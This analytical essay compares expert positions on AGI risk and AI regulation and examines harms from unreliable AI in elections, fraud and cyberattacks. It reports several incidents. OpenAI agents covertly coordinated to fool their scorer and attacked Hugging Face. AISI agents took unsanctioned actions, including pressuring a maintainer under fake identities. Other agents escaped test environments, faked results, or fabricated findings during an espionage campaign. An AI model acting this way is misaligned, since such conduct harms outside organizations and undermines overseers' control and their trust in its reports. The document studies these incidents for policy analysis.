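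Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT4," a fair question about any rule that takes effect at a certain level of capability. Salvaggio raised a related problem in 2026, asking what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement was.

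Marcus would accept most of these demands, and his examples of harm overlap with DAIR's. They differ more over the cause. Marcus attributes much of the harm to a technical fault that better research might fix. DAIR blames the companies' conduct, so in its view even a perfectly reliable model could rest on stolen work and concentrate power. Technical progress could therefore weaken Marcus's case for rules more than DAIR's.

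Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, and three colleagues, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, made a different case for the same priority in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Unlike DAIR, they were willing to say that current models arguably have a form of intelligence, and they accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence was possible.

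Richards and colleagues then asked how a superintelligent AI could wipe people out. One species usually destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligent system would need to keep people alive until machines ran everything from mines and shipping to power plants and chip factories. It could not hunt people unless someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centers people choose to build. They argued that each of these developments would take a long time and be easy to see, and called them checkpoints at which a hypothetical risk would become pressing and people could still intervene.

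Until then, they argued, the extinction debate costs more than it is worth. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems. A rule made for one danger can also get in the way of another. Restricting the open release of models might help stop a rogue AI, for example, but it could weaken efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. They compared the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is:

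tiny probability × infinite cost = infinite expected cost

They said that anyone who reasons this way can never put another problem first. They did not want research on existential risk to stop. They thought some of it, including work on detecting manipulation by AI systems, would bring immediate benefits.

The comparison with Pascal works against people who think the probability is tiny, but it has little force against Amodei, who predicted a finite economic disaster in 6 to 12 months. The checkpoints are also about extinction, and a swarm that hijacks computers would not have to wait for automated mines. Richards and colleagues granted that flawed, less intelligent AI could kill millions of people, so their argument is compatible with rules against catastrophes short of extinction.

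Their claim about attention is plausible in principle but hard to measure. They wrote that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms and that "the converse is not true." That seems right for manipulation, since defenses against today's scams should also help against cleverer systems. It is less obvious for other present-day rules, because a company could disclose all its training data and still lose control of its agents.

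### AI spreads slowly, so build resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They doubt that AGI is a useful milestone. If AGI means a system that can do every economically valuable task, they argued, then automation will keep changing which tasks count, because people will turn to new kinds of work and the old kinds will lose value.

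The core of their argument is the distinction between what a model can do and what people do with it. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and organizations then have to adopt those applications and adapt to them. Narayanan illustrated these stages with software in a set of slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage might bring software made to fit each person. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage, the invention of methods.

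The gap between a model and a dependable product can be wide. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had let it use data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in practice it was learning from the diagnosis it should have made. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn from millions of games against itself in a few hours.

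Adoption takes time even when a product works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) dismisses the famous chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, because opening a chatbot to see what it does is very different from reorganizing one's work around it.

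Marcus also uses those 100 million users in his argument. This is not a contradiction, because slow change in the workplace limits AI's effect on the economy but doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a vulnerable person bad advice on the first day.

Their forecast doesn't support deregulation either. They expect AI to spread slowly in dangerous fields partly because regulators already control those fields, as the FDA does with medical devices. They also wrote that society "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell pointed out that their argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

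Kapoor and Narayanan oppose requiring a permit to build or release powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they replied in May 2026 to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view on jobs but not on safety. They conceded that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since a criminal does not have to wait for a large organization to change its habits. They rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

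Kapoor and Narayanan compared licensing with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were enormously expensive but could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and they estimated that freely available models were only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control more and more of what people could publish, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo its work. They would rather governments help hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, since these measures help wherever an attack comes from.

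Cybersecurity gave Kapoor and Narayanan a good precedent for favoring resilience. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Their argument is weaker on whether governments will do the work. They admitted that the American government was not good at coordinating many agencies and that its record on resilience was underwhelming. Even if resilience is the better policy, it will not protect patients at a hospital that never gets the help.

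The two have become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the software. They also thought people could keep AI under control without first solving alignment. But they acknowledged in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the main claim in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement arrived.

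When Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI had automated, Narayanan replied in an online note that many companies now had AI write nearly all their code, but the predicted explosion in software had not followed. People still had to do the work between the tasks they gave to AI. He valued this human bottleneck as a means of control, and thought a fully closed loop, in which AI improved itself without people, could remove that control. He said such a loop was arguably a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. His position is close to that of Amodei, whose outline for a law would limit the speed of AI development for the same reason.

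### Restricting research is premature

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects LLMs to fall short of human-level AI, as Marcus does. He prefers that term to "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is too specialized to be called "general." He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build AI with world models.

In talks in 2025 he supported this with some arithmetic. A large language model trains on about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text, more than a person could read in hundreds of thousands of years. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at about 2 million bytes a second:

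16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

LeCun calculates that a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as a large language model gets from its training text, and has learned from it how the physical world behaves. He infers that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text. Text does leave out a lot, but his calculation counts raw bytes, and much of what a child sees repeats what came a moment earlier. The calculation also has little bearing on systems trained on images and video.

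In October 2023, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. He thought it premature to debate existential risk before anyone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. In remarks the BBC reported that June, he compared AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist yet, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. On this view, rules for a machine nobody knows how to build would be guesses, and they would restrict the researchers who might find out how to build a safe one.

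LeCun has also suggested what a safe AI system might look like. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the actions that score best against its objectives. Part of the score would come from a fixed module that training could not change, where developers could build in limits on behavior. They would still have to write limits that covered every situation that mattered, which safety researchers regard as one of the hardest parts of alignment.

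Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and the education company Coursera, made the best-known remark in this camp in 2015, when he said that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He has since said that AGI is decades away. In January 2026, in his newsletter The Batch, he proposed a test for AGI in which a judge gives an AI system a computer with internet access and several days of work, then compares its work with a skilled professional's. The test is demanding because the judge can choose the tasks, so developers cannot train for a known set of questions.

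Ng's main argument about regulation does not depend on when AGI arrives. In June 2024, when California was considering a safety bill for large models, he wrote that legislators should regulate applications rather than technology. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so nobody can tell from the motor alone whether the product will be safe. He thought a law that held the maker of a general-purpose model responsible for whatever others did with it would discourage people from releasing models openly and do little for safety.

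In July 2025, after Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that he supported, Ng also argued that lobbyists have their best chance of winning anticompetitive rules while a technology is new and legislators do not understand it. He thought that with more time, regulators could learn which risks were real. He and LeCun have accused large companies of using fear of AI to burden open-source competitors. Marcus also warned the Senate about regulatory capture, but he still wanted an agency.

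Ng's distinction works best for a product with a clear purpose. Senator Hirono objected to IBM's similar proposal on the grounds that one tool can serve many uses, and her objection applies to Ng's distinction too. A law that covered only applications also might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, before anyone had put them into an application.

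It also counts against LeCun's idea that serious safety work can wait for a better design. Agents built on today's methods may learn far less efficiently than a cat and still break into a company. LeCun's timeline is also shorter than his reputation suggests. In October 2024, TechCrunch reported that he thought human-level AI could be about ten years away. A decade is not long for a legislature to set up an agency and train its staff, so if that estimate is right, the case for waiting rests mostly on how little anyone can know in advance about the design.

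### Where the positions differ

People's AGI timelines alone do not determine which policies they support. Marcus and Ng both think AGI is decades away, yet Marcus wants a federal agency and Ng wanted to temporarily stop states from regulating AI. Amodei believes AI is speeding up its own development but rejected a pause in the same month that Marcus, who does not believe this, called for one. Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades but would still regulate fully automated self-improvement. They differ at least as much over whether the danger comes from building, releasing or using a system, and over whom they trust to act, as they do over timelines.

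In the last column, "inferred" marks an answer that follows from the argument but that its holders have not given themselves.

| Position | Is AGI near? | Are present systems dangerous? | What should governments regulate? | What would change their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No; he loosely suggested 50 years in 2023 | Yes, because they are unreliable and very many people use them | Wide release, with safety reviews before and after; since 2026, also a pause on AI that people cannot trust | Inferred: LLMs that proved dependable in unfamiliar situations |
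| Tegmark and Amodei | It may be; Tegmark gave no date, and Amodei thinks AI is accelerating its own development | Yes, but mostly as a warning about stronger systems | Development as well as release, through licenses (Tegmark) or embedded evaluators and limits on speed (Amodei) | Tegmark would license a system whose developer proved it safe; Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible |
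| DAIR and Richards and colleagues | They consider it the wrong focus for policy | Yes, through surveillance, manipulation, exploited labor and concentrated power | Companies' conduct and present uses, with disclosure of training data | Richards and colleagues: fully automated supply chains, or AI in control of weapons of mass destruction. DAIR, inferred: little, since its case does not rest on a forecast |
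| Narayanan and Kapoor | They doubt that it is a useful milestone and expect large effects to take decades | Yes, especially through misuse | High-stakes uses, along with investment in resilience; Narayanan would add fully automated self-improvement | Recursive self-improvement, which they say would make their thesis more likely to be wrong |
| LeCun and Ng | No; Ng says decades, LeCun said perhaps ten years in 2024 | In some applications | Applications, leaving research free | LeCun: a design for a system that learns as well as a cat. Ng, inferred: AI that passes his test of professional work |

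## How an unreliable system can be dangerous

Critics were accusing AI skeptics of contradicting themselves before Marcus testified. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote in his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* that he could understand wanting to get rid of GPT because it worked too well. He had more trouble with the view that GPT is a defective, overhyped product, "yet it's also terrifying and needs to be shut down immediately." He was describing a general attitude, though elsewhere in the post he teased Marcus for asking what Microsoft had known about Sydney, and when.

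He made the charge more precise a few weeks later in a comment under *Quips are what I've got*. He argued that someone who believes LLMs produce only rubbish, but also that they are dangerous enough to regulate or ban immediately, seems to need a third belief: that most people are "complete morons" who will fall for a worthless scam unless the government protects them.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because two beliefs don't contradict each other if a third can connect them, and a less insulting third belief might also work. One reader replied that fake articles were already cluttering search results and that scammers were imitating voices, neither of which required the victims to be morons. Another said it was just as hard to believe that chatbots were a "galactic leap" and also benign. Aaronson answered that he thought they were either a galactic leap or relatively benign. His answer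 leaves out the kind of system Marcus describes, which is accurate enough that people use it but still makes enough mistakes to hurt some of them.

Marcus made much the same point in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a response to the journalist Casey Newton. Newton had contrasted the view that AI is fake with the view that it is "real and dangerous." Marcus called this a false dichotomy and described today's tools as "already powerful (though unreliable and untrustworthy) and therefore dangerous." One of his examples was a military that picks targets with a system known to hallucinate.

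Users don't have to be foolish to be misled. Suppose one chatbot gets half its answers wrong, so people check 99 answers out of every 100. Another gets only 2% wrong, so people check half. In 1,000 answers from each, users would miss five of the first chatbot's errors and ten of the second's. These invented numbers illustrate how a better product can mislead people more often if they trust it more. Some victims, such as Turley, the law professor, had not asked a chatbot anything.

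### Two meanings of "unreliable"

A capability failure happens when a system cannot do its task or gets it wrong. A control failure happens when a system does something its developers or users did not want, perhaps very competently. The chatbot that cited a nonexistent Washington Post article had a capability failure. Sydney had a control failure when it told a journalist to get a divorce. It wrote fluently, but Microsoft presumably didn't want it to say that. People, including Marcus, call both kinds of system unreliable.

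The difference between capability failures and control failures matters because technical progress affects them differently. A more capable system has fewer capability failures, almost by definition. Its control failures may become no rarer and do more damage, because a system that is good at breaking into computers can do more harm when it breaks into the wrong one. Aaronson's charge applies only to capability failures, since it isn't paradoxical for a powerful machine to be out of control.

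Marcus blames both on the lack of a world model, which suggests that they should occur together. There is a little evidence that they do. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models that cheat more on tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a nonexistent software tool. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency and says the cause might be something else, such as the developer's priorities. It doesn't test whether a missing world model is responsible.

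### How reliable is reliable enough?

Some simple arithmetic shows how a system can be too unreliable for useful work and still reliable enough to do harm. Take an agent that has to complete 100 steps in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time:

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

It finishes the job only about 37% of the time, which is a good reason not to leave it alone with long tasks. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job. Both assumptions can be too pessimistic. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9% and it finishes about 90% of its jobs. If its errors cluster in a few difficult jobs, it will also finish more of the others. (Researchers have measured how long a task agents can complete, which is better evidence about progress than a made-up error rate.)

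Now take an attempt that works only 5% of the time, and let the system try 100 times:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994

A system that fails 19 times out of 20 is almost certain to succeed at least once if it can try many times. An employee with that failure rate would soon lose their job, but a program searching for a way into a computer may need to succeed only once. A criminal could exploit this on purpose, and an AI agent could also break in with no criminal involved.

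This result assumes that the attempts are independent, that failures have few consequences for the attacker, and that nobody notices them. If "5%" means that the system can open one lock in 20 and has no chance with the rest, trying the same lock 100 times leaves the probability of success at 5%. If a defender notices and shuts the system out after ten attempts, the probability of at least one success falls to about 40%, even if the attempts are independent. If each failure costs a lot of money or exposes the attacker, there may never be a second attempt.

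Retries can help with useful work too. An agent with a 37% chance of finishing a job has about a 99% chance of finishing it at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone still has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy when a computer can test the result and hard when a lawyer has to read it. So the 100-step calculation is a weaker argument against automating programming than against automating legal work.

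Marcus's argument about reach rests on multiplying uses by error rate. With 100 million uses a day and one error in 10,000 uses:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 errors a day

If the errors were independent, there would be roughly 10,000 every day. If a faulty update caused them all, the average would be the same, but there might be none for 99 days and a million on the hundredth, which would be much harder to deal with. If users caught 99% of the errors, an average of only 100 a day would get through.

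The multiplication leaves out the errors that people would have made without the chatbot. A regulator would need to know about those errors, and how much damage each error does, before deciding that the product did more harm than good.

### Invented cases and self-harm lawsuits

The best-documented accidents are in court records. In June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

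Many others have made the same mistake. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions in which courts had found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. The database covers only cases that somebody noticed, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The cases are still a reply to Aaronson's point about morons, since many of these people were trained lawyers with a professional duty to check their sources.

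Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm involve much worse injuries, but courts have established less about them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an abusive and sexualized relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbots had caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

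The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done all of these things in the same long series of conversations.

If the allegations are true, these were not capability failures, because a chatbot that can keep a teenager's attention for months is good at conversation. The Raines blamed deliberate design choices, so on their account even "control failure" may understate the company's responsibility. Their account fits DAIR's complaint about corporate conduct at least as well as it fits Marcus's complaint about the technology.

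In February 2023, Aaronson wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had died because of ChatGPT. He wanted to reserve the term "dangerous alignment failure" for cases in which someone suffered real harm or received real help with something like fraud, because he feared the public would stop listening if critics applied it to every rude answer. That is a reasonable standard. The lawsuits allege the sort of harm he had in mind, though neither a complaint nor a settlement proves the allegations.

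### Agents that reached real systems

The 2026 incidents are harder to reconcile with Marcus's view of AI as mediocre. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

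OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

METR checked a small sample of transcripts for signs that the agents had misunderstood their instructions. It found no agent that had concluded the hacking was part of the task, and agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but it very rarely stopped them.

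The attack was therefore a control failure by skilled systems, but those systems were also badly wrong about their situation. Within hours of starting to communicate, they worked out how to produce a passing answer for any of their tasks. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. If so, hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company to avoid a check that did not exist.

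Marcus could fairly call that unreliable. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, which partly made up for their errors. When one agent found something that worked, it could tell the rest, so their attempts were not independent. This helped them, because a single success could benefit hundreds of agents.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could redact confidential information. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

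The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

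Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's figure works out to about one run in 23,500. In AISI's challenge, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and those nine were all but one of the runs with such actions. The two rates are too far apart for either to represent how often agents misbehave in general. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so its rate can't be used to estimate how often commercial chatbots misbehave. Anthropic's figure shows that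 a company can run a very large number of tests and still have a few that reach other people's computers.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents make it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak event, but a list of incidents can't show how often agents behave this way.

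### Were the testers to blame?

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks these incidents are a poor reason to slow AI down. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026) attributes the incidents at Anthropic, and similar ones at Meta, to human error. The testers had designed exercises to run without internet access but accidentally provided it. When a model reached real systems, Anthropic said, "it treated them as part of the exercise." Londoño thinks it is unfair to hold back a product because of its testers' mistakes.

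He conceded that the OpenAI case was a stronger example of lost control, and compared it to a wish on a monkey's paw, which comes true in a way nobody wanted. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, similarly called AISI's incident "genie behavior." Neither comparison requires the agents to be malicious, since a control failure can consist of an agent simply pursuing a goal too far. Scientific American noted that headlines about a "rogue" agent suggested a rebellion, and quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, who said that it had not really run amok.

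The investigators' findings support Londoño in part. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI had also failed to tell the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet. But it said the configuration "does not fully explain the behaviours," because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not determine how far the agents had understood that their actions were real. METR's transcripts are stronger evidence against blaming the testers alone, since they show agents recognizing that the attack was out of bounds and joining it anyway.

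Even when human error explains an incident, the model may still be at fault. An agent that cannot tell a real company from a simulated one has a dangerous weakness, the kind Marcus means when he says that LLMs lack a dependable picture of the world. Human error is also a common reason for safety rules, because testers will keep making mistakes. Londoño accepted that companies should take loss of control seriously and improve their test environments, but he opposed a pause because he thought it would let attackers catch up with defenders. These incidents do little to settle that dispute.

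They do support Marcus's call for outside oversight, but they also show that an agency that tests dangerous systems needs safeguards of its own. AISI is the sort of public body he wants to check AI systems, and it caused an incident while doing so. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

The incidents fit the rest of his argument less well. In 2023 he warned about mediocre AI with very many users, but these agents had access and skill. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and AISI said the configurations it tested were not commercially available. A chatbot that invents court cases is dangerous because people trust it too much, but nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to trust OpenAI's agents.

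## Whether unreliable AI helps people who mean harm

People who use AI to hurt others can tolerate a high error rate if each failure sets them back only a little, which depends on the crime. A fraudster whose message fools nobody has lost almost nothing. Someone trying to grow a virus may spend weeks on a procedure before discovering that it failed, and may never find out which step went wrong. The same LLM could therefore be good enough for one crime and useless for another.

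### Elections and persuasion

Propaganda doesn't have to be true, so propagandists have little reason to mind that a model invents facts. They need fluent text that stays on message, which LLMs could already write in 2023. When Marcus warned the Senate about elections and democracy that May, he predicted "persuasive lies" on a scale humanity had never seen. He was predicting both what people would try and what would happen as a result, and the second is a much larger claim.

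In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents got a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. One senator cited the calls at a hearing on election deepfakes as a sign that AI was already interfering with elections, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. But Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

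Researchers found little evidence that AI-generated disinformation affected the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only 27 pieces of it that went viral during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. The institute later found no evidence that such material had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections.

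Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made equally misleading versions of the rest cheaply without AI, and concluded that demand for political misinformation mattered more than supply.

These studies are better at finding public posts than private conversations, so they could miss a chatbot that argues with one voter at a time. Nobody can rerun an election without the deepfakes to see whether the result changes, either. The studies are evidence against a large and obvious effect in 2024, but they can't rule out a small one.

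Later cases look much the same. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won by a wide margin. In Kenya, which is due to vote in 2027, someone used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the campaign reached no real people.

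Anthropic also described a more ambitious operation, which it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. The campaign spread across several platforms. AI had made the writing easier, but the operator still needed an audience, and Anthropic couldn't confirm that the campaign had attracted broad public attention or affected policy.

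Experiments give more reason to worry about future elections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the team works at AISI, the University of Oxford or both. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

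The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

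AI seems to have won largely by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and that participants were very poor at noticing when the AI made things up. The first finding is a correlation, since nobody assigned false claims at random, but it suggests that hallucinations do little to protect the public from propaganda.

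These results still don't show that a chatbot can decide an election. The study measured how people rated policies, not how they voted. Its participants had agreed to take part for money, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will talk to a machine for 14 minutes. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

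A separate team, including Hause Lin and David Rand, came closer to measuring votes. Before the 2024 American election, they had people talk to chatbots that argued for one candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually find for political advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

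Even a persuasive chatbot needs reach. Suppose that a million people vote, a campaign gets 20,000 of them to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those switch sides:

20,000 × 0.03 = 600 votes, which changes the margin by 1,200 votes, or 0.12 percentage points

With these invented numbers, the campaign's chatbot would decide only a very close race, and the other side could use one too. If the campaign reached ten times as many people, the margin would move by 1.2 points, enough to decide more races. Few campaigns could reach that many, but the companies that run popular chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people a week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Marcus raised a similar concern in 2023 when he put the article about opinionated models into the record.

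Marcus was right that people would use AI to interfere with elections, and later experiments support his view that it can be very persuasive. There is still no good evidence that AI has changed who won a national election. His broader statement about democracy is hard to test because he didn't say what would count as a threat coming true.

### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud requires slightly more of AI than propaganda does, because the victim has to do something specific, usually send money. But a fraudster can write to thousands of people and profit from a few, and anyone who notices a mistake stops replying.

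Impersonating a particular person is harder, since the imitation has to convince someone who may know them, but it can also pay much better. In early 2024, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The deepfakes only had to work until one employee approved the payments.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the roughly one million complaints IC3 received that year and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Most of the total losses, $17.7 billion, came from cyber-enabled fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

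The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $21,000 overall. The type of crime could explain the whole difference, so these averages don't show that AI makes fraud more profitable. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI losses to investment scams, or 71% of the AI total. Investment scams made up only 41% of all losses, and their victims lost about $118,000 per complaint on average.

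It is also unclear what the AI figure measures. Victims can report AI only if they notice or suspect it, and a convincing voice clone would leave them thinking they had spoken to a person. The FBI acknowledged that its count might be too low. But a complaint might also mention AI because a fraudster had promised huge profits from an AI trading program, whether or not the program existed. IC3 lists losses of $929 million from romance and confidence scams and $798 million from government impersonation, the crimes in which imitation would seem most useful, but doesn't say how much of either involved AI.

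Even an accurate count of frauds that used AI wouldn't show how much money people lost because of AI, since many of the same criminals would have managed without it. Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. If every AI fraud the FBI counted had depended on AI, and none had replaced an older kind of fraud, they would account for about a fifth of that increase. The true share could be much smaller, or larger if most victims didn't notice the AI. The figures show that AI is now a normal part of some expensive frauds, but not that it caused most of the recent growth in losses.

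### Cyberattacks

Hackers can often tell right away whether an attempt has worked, for example by seeing if a stolen password opens an account. That makes it easy to retry, but each failure may alert a defender, so errors are riskier for hackers than for fraudsters.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded.

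Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The group mostly used ordinary, publicly available security tools, so its advantage came from having AI run them faster than any human team could.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle was evidently small, since two to ten minutes of review could keep Claude working for hours.

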